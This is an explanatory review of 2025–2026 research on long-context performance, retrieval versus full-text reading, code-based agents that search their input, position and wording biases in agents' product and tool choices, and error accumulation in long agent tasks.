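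*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their input, found that higher reasoning effort often made little difference on inputs below 4,000 tokens but helped more models as the input grew. Scores still fell with length at every level of effort. However, the longer inputs also contained more to learn, so some of the decline may come from added difficulty rather than length itself.

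The same problem affects tests on documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median fall of 10.4 points. Many models invented answers more often about things the documents never mentioned, and GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. One model showed no decline, although the paper claims elsewhere that every model degrades.

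Some experiments find that length has almost no effect. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many separate items to process in one prompt. Adding irrelevant text to each item more than doubled the average length, but success rates stayed broadly similar for the same number of items. Performance fell as the number of items grew. For such tasks, splitting the items between several calls is likely to help more than trimming each one.

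## Does a million-token window make retrieval unnecessary?

A million-token window can hold several novels, but many document collections are still far too large for it. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the window of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 1.05 million tokens, compared with 4,000 to 32,000 for GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts the documents of BrowseComp-Plus at about 750 million tokens, enough to fill GPT-5.5's window more than 700 times.

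A system can put the whole collection in the context, retrieve a few passages, or leave the text in files and let the model search and read it with code. Only the last two work for a collection larger than the window. When the collection fits, reading all of it has usually produced more correct answers than a single search, but at many times the cost.

### Whole manuals and whole novels

In 2024, *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* compared retrieval with giving the model the full text. According to the summary in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, the full text generally gave better answers but cost much more, so the 2024 paper proposed choosing a method for each question based on its difficulty. Hamilton and colleagues cite another study from that year in which retrieval beat the full text, with fewer tokens, when the passages stayed in their original order.

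Hamilton and colleagues ran their own comparison on 162 safety questions about a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a collaborative robot. Experts had checked the reference answers, and GPT-5 Pro graded the models against them. GPT-5.4 mini answered 75.9% correctly with the manuals for all three machines in its context, 67.3% with passages from an embedding search and 62.3% with passages from a keyword search. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 70.4%, 63.6% and 59.3% under the same three conditions. Both models scored highest with the full manuals, but the lead over embedding search was only 14 questions for mini and 11 for nano, so its size is uncertain.

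Using the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question as retrieval. Nano with the full manuals did slightly better than mini with retrieval, but it would still cost about seven times as much, even though nano's input tokens are nearly four times cheaper.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 103 novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. The researchers wrote 1,124 questions with the help of online plot summaries and dropped every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book. The models received three passages of 512 tokens, searched the book themselves up to eight times, or read the whole novel. These are the results for models with million-token windows, with thinking turned on for both Gemini models.

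| Model | Three passages | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |

Three passages make up less than 1% of an average novel, so retrieving more of them would probably have narrowed the gap. Plot questions also tend to depend on events in several chapters. Even so, the best score any model reached by searching was 64.8%, well below the three best scores for reading the whole book.

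The main danger of retrieval is that it misses a passage the model needs. When given three passages, the models either all answered correctly or all failed on two thirds of the questions, which suggests that the passages mattered more than which model read them. Of the questions that every model had missed, 72.6% were solved by at least one model when the models could search repeatedly.

Reading everything removes that danger, but the model still has to find and use the right part. GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from having the whole novel. As the evidence on long inputs would predict, accuracy fell as books got longer for every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, and the newest ones may well do better on long books.

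### Paying for the full text only when necessary

*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) tested a newer version of the 2024 routing idea. Its system tries retrieval first, then uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to decide which questions to send to a model that reads the full text. It sent 18.2% of the questions to that model.

The system scored 56.9% on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, compared with 58.4% for reading the full text every time and 41.2% for simple retrieval. The difference between the system and full reading is within the margin of error, but the system cost an average of 2.4 cents per question, down from 8.2 cents for full reading.

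Retrieval also avoided one weakness of long inputs. When the model had to find the value paired with a given key among 500,000 tokens, full reading was 14 percentage points less accurate if the pair was in the middle. The routing system handled 82% of these questions with retrieval alone, which put the pair at the start of a short input. Exact keys are easy to search for, so this task favours retrieval.

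### What fifty questions cost

Suppose a company has a collection of 900,000 tokens and 50 questions about it. Reading the whole collection for each question takes 45 million input tokens, while retrieving 5,000 tokens per question takes 250,000. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists input prices of $5 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 and $10 for Claude Fable 5. For both, text read from a cache costs a tenth of the normal price.

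| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, no caching | $225.00 | $450.00 |
| Whole collection, cached after the first question | $26.55 | $62.10 |
| 5,000 retrieved tokens per question | $1.25 | $2.50 |

The GPT-5.5 figure with caching includes $4.50 for the first reading and $0.45 for each of the 49 later readings. Storing text in Claude's cache for an hour costs double, so the first reading costs $18.00 and each later one $0.90. These figures exclude the cost of generating answers, the cost of building a search index and any surcharge for very long prompts.

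Reading the full text costs 180 times as much as retrieval without caching, and 21 to 25 times as much with it. If reading everything produced four more correct answers out of 50, roughly the gain in the factory test, each extra correct answer would cost about $56 on GPT-5.5 without caching and $6 with it. Six dollars is a low price for a correct answer about an emergency stop, but it may be too much for a shop's customer service.

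These savings depend on placing the collection first and the question last, so that every request begins with the same text. The questions must also arrive close together. If they came more than an hour apart, Claude's cached copy would expire each time, and storing it again for every question would cost $900 in total, twice the price without caching.

### Keeping the input in a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even the user's own input out of the context. The method, RLM for short, stores the input in a programming session, and the model writes code to examine it. Take an invented task of counting how many of 100,000 customer emails complain about late delivery:

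1. The software saves all the emails as one variable. The model receives only a short description of it: its length, its opening words and how to read parts of it.
2. The model writes a command that prints a small slice, to find out how the emails are separated.
3. The software runs the command and adds only the length and the beginning of the output to the context, so printing too much can't fill the window.
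4. The model writes a loop that takes 100 emails at a time and calls a language model to count the complaints in each batch. The code stores the 1,000 counts in another variable and adds them up.
5. The model saves the total in a variable called Final, which ends the run and returns the answer.

An ordinary agent can also delegate work to other model calls, but it usually has to write out each request, while a loop can start a thousand of them in a few lines of code. At recursion depth 0, the model can run code but can't call another model. At depth 1, the calls in step 4 go to a plain model. At depth 2 or more, they can go to further RLMs that split up their own batches.

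Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the calls inside the code. The questions in CodeQA are about software projects of up to 4.2 million tokens. Their version of BrowseComp-Plus supplies 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of a 131,000-token input and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs is only 32,000 tokens long, but its answers depend on nearly every pair of entries. The scores are percentages.

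| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, input in the context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises as the window fills | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

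GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in its window of 272,000 tokens. On that task and CodeQA, most of the gain came from keeping the input outside the context. OpenCode, an ordinary open-source coding agent, did slightly better than the RLM once it had the input in a file. On the other two tasks, calling models from inside the code made a large difference. Between depth 0 and depth 1, the score rose from 36.0% to 56.0% on OOLONG and from 43.9% to 58.0% on OOLONG-Pairs, though these results come from only 50 and 20 questions. The summarising agent was also at a disadvantage because GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, wrote its summaries.

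On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM at depth 1 cost an average of $0.99 per question, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 that Zhang and colleagues estimate for GPT-5 mini to read all the documents once. Costs varied widely. The typical run was cheaper than a plain GPT-5 call, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average above the cost of that call.

The method also depends on the model writing good code. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made many more syntax errors, allowing model calls lowered the CodeQA score from 66.0% to 56.0%. A poor first decision about how to divide the input also hurt the final result, although the models often recovered.

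### Coding agents as readers

OpenCode's results suggest that an ordinary coding agent may be enough. Cao and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5. They saved each collection as text files and gave the agent the files' location and the question, with no special instructions about how to search. For comparison, they also had GPT-5 read the text directly, answer from ten retrieved documents or chunks, or search repeatedly with an embedding retriever. Each test used 200 questions. The table gives the score, with the average cost per question in brackets.

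| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | Oolong, synthetic | Oolong, real | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | 20.0 ($0.28) | 59.2 ($1.42) | 22.5 ($0.77) | 61.0 ($0.43) |
| One retrieval | 65.0 ($0.11) | 45.5 ($0.05) | 13.4 ($0.03) | 50.5 ($0.02) |
| Repeated retrieval | 72.5 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.09) | 19.1 ($0.17) | 59.0 ($0.06) |
| Codex | 88.5 ($0.70) | 71.8 ($0.19) | 33.7 ($0.42) | 61.5 ($0.13) |

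On BrowseComp-Plus, the model received only a random 100,000 tokens of the collection, so the 20.0% result isn't a fair measure of full reading. For documents longer than 200,000 tokens, GPT-5 read overlapping sections and then combined its answers.

One question in the real Oolong set asked for the last spell a character cast in each episode of a 385,000-token transcript. Codex wrote a script that split the transcript by episode and searched for spells. The script missed many, so Codex looked at the output, noticed how the speakers referred to spells, and changed the script. On LongBench v2, where Codex wrote almost no code, it did no better than GPT-5 reading the documents directly.

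Cao and colleagues report an average gain of 17.3% over the best published results. More than half of that comes from the real Oolong set, where the relative gain was 56%. The average gain on the other four tests is about 8%. The published scores also come from different samples of questions or from the full sets, so the comparisons in the table are more informative.

Adding a BM25 search tool lowered Codex's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 88.5% to 78.5%. The agent ran about a third fewer searches of its own, and Cao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too much on the tool's rankings. An embedding tool lowered the score to 84.0%, but in a separate test on 100 of the questions it raised the score from 89% to 90%. These results are reasonable evidence that BM25 tools hurt the agent's performance, but weak evidence that embedding tools do.

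An agent that searches with code can fail by never looking in the right place or by looking for the wrong words. In another Oolong example, the agent had to find which user had the most contradictory sentence pairs, and its script began by looking for words such as "no", "not" and "never". That rule misses pairs such as "The man is asleep" followed by "The man is running". The script still produces a count, with no sign that cases are missing. Calling a language model on each pair, as an RLM can, would catch more contradictions but cost more.

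How often the search itself fails depends on the material. *ContextBench* (2026) found that four leading models still had difficulty retrieving the code needed to fix software problems. But *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents had already identified the right file in 72% to 81% of the runs that failed. Software offers unusually good clues, since an error message often names the file. A folder of letters or reports doesn't offer such clues, and the terminal agents described earlier got much worse as their collection grew.

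### Searching the agent's own history

A long-running agent produces a large collection of records of its own. Fox and colleagues built PRO-LONG, a memory system for such agents. The harness writes every observation, action and result to a log file outside the context instead of summarising the history, and the agent queries the file with text searches and Python.

They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to work out each game's rules by playing. The score compares how many actions the agent and a person need. The baseline was the same coding agent without the log, though it could still save its own notes. Over five runs with GPT-5.5, the log raised the average score from 24.0% to 41.2%, and the gains with other models were similar. WorldModeler, a harness built specifically for these games, scored 45.1% but used 5.8 times as many tokens, weighted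 by price.

The log was of little use without tools to search it. An agent that could only open and read files scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing files to 41.2%. When Fox and colleagues set Codex to shorten its context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log did no worse, but the baseline did worse.

In NetHack, a dungeon game that ends when the character dies, the agent played five games in a row and kept its log between them. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got that far would win. GPT-5.6's best score across the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The log helped only modestly in the first game, when there was no earlier history to search.

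This method suits games well because every log entry has the same format and the boards are grids that code can compare exactly. The log added little in games where the current board already showed how the puzzle worked. A record of meetings or negotiations would be harder to search with code, and Fox and colleagues didn't test one.

### Single facts, whole texts and changing files

Retrieval works best when a question asks about one fact with a distinctive name. In Cao and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, GPT-5 scored 47% with a single BM25 search, at 0.6 cents per question. Codex scored 56% but cost 18 times as much. Putting a whole collection in the context for such a question mostly adds irrelevant text.

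Retrieval is less suited to questions about an entire text, because no small set of passages contains the answer. On both Oolong tests, retrieval did worse than reading the full text, and Codex did better than either method. The same problem can arise when an answer depends on how distant passages fit together. In *LongR* (2026), adding simple retrieval to the small model Qwen3-8B raised its LongBench v2 score only from 33.0% to 34.6%. The paper attributes this to retrieval choosing passages that resemble the question, which can leave out the text that connects them. If the whole document fits in the window, reading it all is the simplest remedy, and code is a good alternative when the task is mostly counting or sorting.

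When a document changes, retrieval needs only a new index entry for it, and code can open the current file, but a copy already in the context stays as it was. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that read a file, edit it, and then try to replace text that their first edit had removed. The paper's system keeps a list of the files the agent is using and inserts the current version of each before every step. Across four models and 573 software tasks, agents with this system used 9% to 50% fewer input tokens and solved about as many tasks as before. The refreshed files go at the end of the prompt, so changing one should leave the cached text before it usable.

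## Does the order and wording of options change what an agent chooses?

An agent that searches a shop or a directory has to pick one from a list of options. There may be no right choice among eight toothpastes, so researchers can't always grade the choice as they would an answer to a factual question. Instead, they measure what changes it by keeping the options the same, assigning their places or descriptions at random, and comparing how often the agent picks each one.

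Suppose an agent buys a certain kettle in 30% of runs when the kettle is listed first and in 10% when it is listed last. If the researchers randomized the order, the competing kettles were on average the same in both sets of runs, so the kettle's position caused the 20-point difference. Sales records from a real shop couldn't show this, because shops tend to put popular products first.

Balancing the order of options can also hide the bias it controls for. A model that always picks the first of two options will choose each one half the time, which looks like indifference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92% across 27 sets of choices between two texts.

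### A shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop with eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each category page showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot of the page and put one product in the cart. In the prompt, the researchers described a shopper with no particular requirements and told the agent to explain its reasoning before choosing.

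The team generated 500 versions of each page. Every version shuffled the products, changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews by random amounts, and gave some of them a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or low-stock label. The team then estimated a score U for each product, which adds up the contributions of its place, labels, price, rating, reviews and identity. The probability of choosing product j is

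P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, which multiplies exp(U) by 3.4. The table uses the published estimates to work out how often each model would choose each place if all eight products were identical. Without position bias, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
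|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st column | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, 2nd column | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, 3rd column | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, 4th column | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, 1st column | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, 2nd column | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, 3rd column | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, 4th column | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

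All three models favoured the top row but different columns. The top left corner was by far the best position with GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average with Claude.

Labels also affected which products the agents chose. The "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. The "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

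The position effects also appeared when the agents received the products as a text list, so misreading the screenshot doesn't explain them. With the text list, Claude was about seven times as likely to choose a product in first place as the same product in last place, while Gemini was most likely to choose a product when it was in third place.

The preferences also changed between versions of the same model. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, and the released version favoured the top row. A seller who pays for a good position may therefore lose the advantage when the model is updated.

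### Rewriting a product's title

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could win sales by rewording a product's title. They picked one product in each category and gave GPT-4.1 its features, a screenshot of the page and the sales figures of its competitors. They asked GPT-4.1 to suggest a new title without inventing features. They then ran 200 purchases with the old title and 200 with the new one, using the same shuffled pages.

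Across eight categories and three shopping models, the product's share rose significantly in six of 24 comparisons (25%), by 9 to 24 percentage points. The average gain over all the comparisons was 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the shopping model. Chance would produce about one significant result in 24, so the effect is probably real, but most rewrites made no clear difference.

The new title for one mouse pad listed its size, material and waterproofing closer to the front. The mouse pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the shopper, but by only 2.0 with Gemini. The new title may have made the relevant facts easier for an agent to find, which would help the buyer. Testing whether empty praise also works requires adding words that contain no facts.

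### Praise without facts

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested this with tools instead of products. Agents often find tools in registries, public directories where each provider writes its own description. In each trial, a model received a request and two tool descriptions and had to call one of the tools. Wang ran every trial with the descriptions in both orders.

The main results come from two studies covering two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis. The praise combined four kinds of claim, such as being the ideal tool or a favourite among developers, and a script checked that it contained no numbers or words about capabilities. Adding it raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 points, from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather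 forecast, raised picks by less than the combined praise with nano and by about as much with mini.

When the two tools had identical descriptions, both models picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second, or roughly 86% to 14%.

The praise test covered 11 subject areas for nano but only three of those for mini. In other areas that Wang held out until the analysis was final, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind of praise had a significant effect. The results are provisional because independent raters had not finished checking the phrases for factual claims. Including every phrase led to the same conclusions.

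An earlier, exploratory study compared sales-heavy tool descriptions with neutral ones on five models. The models chose the tool with the sales-heavy description in 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 95% (DeepSeek-V3) of trials. These descriptions were also longer and used words such as "fastest", so praise doesn't account for the whole effect. When both descriptions were neutral, Claude picked the second tool 79% of the time, while the other models favoured the first.

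### When the praised tool can't do the job

In some of Wang's trials, the praised tool couldn't carry out the request. Across these trials, praise increased how often the unsuitable tool was picked from 6% to 18% with nano and from 0% to 14% with mini.

In a later split of the same data, which was not part of the preregistered plan, neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much the tool was praised. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. For example, one request involved a 300 MB file, and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool in half of the trials without praise and in 80% of those with it.

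The second preregistered study presented capabilities and limits as labelled fields instead of sentences. Compared with prose that included praise, fields without praise raised correct picks by 13.9 points for nano and 3.9 for mini. This comparison changes the format and removes the praise at the same time. Another unplanned analysis separated the two for nano, using only the tasks with numerical limits:

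| Format | Correct picks, no praise | Correct picks, praise on the unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Labelled fields | 88% | 75% |

Without the praise, nano compared limits written in prose almost as well as limits listed in fields, so the fields helped mostly by reducing the effect of the praise. For mini, removing the praise produced the gain, and the fields alone made no clear difference.

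Order also affected whether the user got a tool that worked. When the tools were described in prose and the unsuitable one was praised, nano's rate of correct picks averaged 49%, but it was 71 points lower when the right tool came first than when it came second. That works out to about 13% correct in the first order and 85% in the second. When the tools were described in fields without praise, the two figures were about 78% and 98%.

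### Five tools for the same task

*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied choices between tools meant to be interchangeable. The researchers assembled ten groups of five real online services, such as weather forecasts or translators. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that all five services could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool appeared in each position once.

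An unbiased model would give every tool, and every place in the list, 20% of the picks. The team measured bias as

½ × Σ |share of picks − 0.2|

calculated once over the five tools and once over the five places. A model that always took the first tool listed would score 0.8 for place and 0 for tool, and a model that always took the same tool would score the reverse.

All seven models were biased towards both certain positions and certain tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest position bias, at 0.50, and a tool bias of 0.25. Qwen3 235B had the lowest position bias, at 0.17, but a tool bias of 0.33. Position tended to matter more in groups where no tool was a clear favourite. Most of the models favoured the same tools, so their biases would add up in a real market instead of cancelling out.

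Tools whose descriptions resembled the request tended to be picked more often, but the seven features the team measured explained less than 40% of the variation in picks. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in some groups and hardly changed it in others.

Training can also create a preference for a tool. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool, the model's rate of picking that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A registry can't remove this preference by editing descriptions if the model can still recognise the tool.

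### When does the user lose?

If two tools are identical, the user loses nothing when the agent always takes the first. But the choice moves business from one provider to another, which would change the income of providers who charge per call. Providers also have a reason to add praise to their tools' descriptions, even if they think it is worthless. In Wang's calculation for a market of two tools, praise brings a provider more picks whatever the other provider does. If both add it, their shares return to where they started, despite what they spent on writing it.

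Order and wording harm the user when they lead the agent to choose a worse option. Wang's numerical limits are a clear case, because the chosen tool can't do the job. Another is *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), which tested product choices in which the user's rule left only one correct answer, and added reviews about features the rule didn't mention. The reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing an inferior product, and all five models showed the effect. Mentioning the inferior product mattered much more than praising it, since critical reviews raised the probability of choosing it by 17.1 points and favourable ones by 19.2 points.

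In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money a buyer loses when a sentence in a product listing sways the model. They showed models two matching headphones or coffee machines, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the extra price the models would accept for them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the strongest sentence would cost the buyer up to about $21.

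Buecheler and colleagues found one of the largest premiums when one description said nine out of ten buyers keep the product and the other said one in ten returns it. Both descriptions state the same fact, so paying more for the first is harder to defend than paying a little more for a product described as chosen by 10,000 customers. That isn't always a mistake, because the claim is some evidence of quality.

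The shopping study offers weaker evidence that position harms the buyer. It estimates that a product moved to the top row could cost 113% more with Claude, 91% more with GPT-4.1 and 17% more with Gemini without losing sales. The experiment rarely changed prices by as much as the first two figures, so those two are extrapolations. They are also far off in a simpler test. When eight products differed only in price and one was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the cheaper one in 0.5% of runs, wherever it was on the page. Position seems to matter most when options differ in many features and none is clearly best, which also makes it hard to prove that the buyer lost anything.

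Small advantages in quality were easier to miss than the shopper's stated requirements. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one in 28.7% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the higher-rated one. The test doesn't show whether position caused these mistakes. When the shopper gave a budget, a colour or a brand, GPT-4.1 and Gemini never failed, and Claude failed only on colour, in 3.8% of runs.

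### Smaller effects elsewhere

Other experiments have found much less position bias. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended a hotel in second to fifth place only 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less often than one in first place. Most models were close to neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose songs from randomly ordered lists. Most models' choices were spread almost evenly over the list, more evenly than those of human participants.

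The bias may return with longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which used lists of up to 160 candidates, most models concentrated their choices near the front, and this tendency was strongest in the smaller models. Numbering the candidates in reverse didn't remove the pattern, so a preference for low numbers can't explain it.

The largest effects mostly come from small or older models. Wang's newest models were the two small GPT-5.4 versions and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Allouah and colleagues left out thinking models because they respond slowly. Thinking made accuracy more even across positions when DeepSeek models answered questions, so it might help here too. But o4-mini, which reasons before answering, still picked the first of two neutral tools in about 86% of Wang's exploratory trials. More reasoning couldn't have helped it choose, because it had no grounds to prefer either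 tool. A stronger model might still pick the first of two identical tools but rarely miss a better one, so tests of the strongest models should include options that differ in quality.

### Shuffling the list and hiding the praise

Telling the agent to ignore position helps only a little. In the shopping study, this instruction reduced the advantage of the top row from a factor of 3.5 to 2.8 for Claude and from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1. (The paper describes Claude's change as not significant, but its standard errors suggest that it was.) Also telling the agent that the shopper cared about price helped more, lowering both factors to about 1.8. With the text list, GPT-4.1's preference for first place disappeared when it was given both instructions.

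In Wang's exploratory study, warnings about advertising had little effect, and only Claude reacted clearly. A "Sponsored" label worked better. It lowered picks of the sales-heavy tool by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models but had almost no effect on the fifth, DeepSeek.

A harness or a registry can also shuffle the list before the model receives it. Shuffling divides business more fairly between equal providers, but it doesn't improve the average choice. Nano picked correctly in 49% of the hardest trials, and that figure was already an average over both orders. Hiding the praise and showing the limits as fields did improve the choices, so registries should do this first. Someone would have to verify the fields, since a provider could enter a false limit.

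Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice away from the model. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request, and the software picks one of them at random. In a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools it listed were suitable, and it found 88.6% of all the suitable ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, the score for bias toward particular tools fell from 0.34 to 0.11, and the score for bias toward particular positions in the list fell from 0.42 to 0.08. This works well if the suitable tools are equally good. If one is cheaper or more reliable, a random pick gives up that advantage, so the software should compare price and reliability first.

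An agent can also make the same choice several times with the options in different orders, and act only if it gets the same result each time. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested this with a Qwen model that picked the best of several images. The choice stayed the same for 46% of the prompts, and on those the model's gain over a random pick was 0.123, compared with 0.047 over all prompts. Some of that difference may come from those prompts being easier. Repeating the choice also multiplies the cost of running the model, which is easier to justify for an expensive purchase like a washing machine than for toothpaste. The agent still needs a rule for when the results differ, such as asking the user.

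## Do agents fail on long tasks because their context grows?

Agents succeed less often on long tasks than on short ones, and there are two main explanations. One is that the context fills with old search results and failed attempts, which make the model's answers worse. The other is that a longer task has more steps that can go wrong, so failures would become more likely even if the context stayed short. If context is the cause, a harness can help by removing old text, but if the number of steps is the cause, the agent has to make fewer mistakes per step or catch more of them.

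An ordinary agent adds text at every step, so comparing long runs with short ones can't separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of taking more steps. Harder problems also take more steps, so long runs would fail more often even if neither had any effect.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability r, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing H steps is then

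r^H

With r = 0.98, the agent succeeds on 82% of 10-step tasks, 36% of 50-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to calculate the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s) / ln(r). The success rate falls to 50% at 34 steps when r = 0.98, 69 steps when r = 0.99 and 693 steps when r = 0.999. When r is already high, a tiny increase in r makes much longer tasks possible.

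Agents on real tasks often take this many steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents in a collection of 2,518 trajectories averaged 28 steps on software problems and 33 on command-line tasks, with some runs reaching 200. But agents can recover from many mistakes, such as opening the wrong file. If the agent in the example repaired three quarters of its mistakes, its effective r would rise from 0.98 to 0.995, and its success rate over 100 steps from 13% to 61%.

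### Searches that end too early

The most detailed evidence for the context explanation comes from the June 2026 study by Xia and colleagues. They ran four open models, with a limit of 100 turns, on 100 BrowseComp questions, BrowseComp-Plus and xbench-DeepSearch, another web search test. They sorted the runs by whether the agent gave up, answered while its reasoning still expressed doubt, answered confidently, or reached a limit without answering.

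Accuracy fell sharply as runs grew longer. Confident wrong answers were more common in shorter runs. In longer runs, agents mostly gave up or gave a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, these two outcomes made up 45% to 58% of each model's runs, and no run ended because it reached a limit.

One question asked who governed, in 2005, the state that has the lowest population density in its country, shares its state bird with another state, and has a border of more than 800 kilometres with a neighbouring state. The agent considered only US states. It noted that Alaska borders no other state and doesn't share its bird, but still answered with Alaska's governor. The correct answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, who governed Arunachal Pradesh in India.

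Agents also ended inconclusively on questions they could solve. Xia and colleagues ran each question five times, and even on questions the model answered correctly at least four times, the failed runs often ended inconclusively.

To find out what made these endings more likely, the team had another model label each step according to whether the agent's reasoning showed repeated failure or a lack of progress. Among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of such steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively. Longer runs were also generally more likely to end this way than shorter runs with a similar share. Failed attempts and length therefore each seem to matter, but these are correlations, and a hard question can cause a long search, many failed attempts and an inconclusive ending.

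Prompting the agent to continue after an inconclusive ending barely helped. With up to two such prompts, the rate of these endings fell by at most 0.4 percentage points across two models and three benchmarks. This may be because the failed attempts were still in the context when the agent resumed, although some agents may have had no better approach to try.

### Seven ways to manage the history

Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of shortening what the model receives. Three use compaction, which means writing a summary. One does this when the context reaches a set length, another every ten turns, and the third when half of the last ten turns show the agent struggling. "Discard" removes every tool result except the last once the context reaches a set length. "Keep latest" keeps only the tool results from the last three turns, and a variant adds summaries. The seventh method, FoldAgent,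 lets the main agent delegate subtasks to sub-agents, which return only short reports.

The first two columns of figures give average accuracy over the three benchmarks. The others are for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp.

| Method | Accuracy, GLM-4.7 | Accuracy, Qwen3.5-397B | Tool calls | Inconclusive endings | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 54.4% | 27.7 | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| Summary at a set length | 60.4% | 59.3% | 62.8 | 1.4% | 41.6% |
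| Summary every ten turns | 58.2% | 60.7% | 65.3 | 0.2% | 48.8% |
| Summary when struggling | 60.3% | 59.3% | 58.6 | 1.6% | 43.4% |
| Discard | 59.5% | 60.3% | 46.3 | 33.6% | 10.2% |
| Keep latest | 59.9% | 60.1% | 50.3 | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Keep latest, with summaries | 60.2% | 62.9% | 50.1 | 31.0% | 12.8% |
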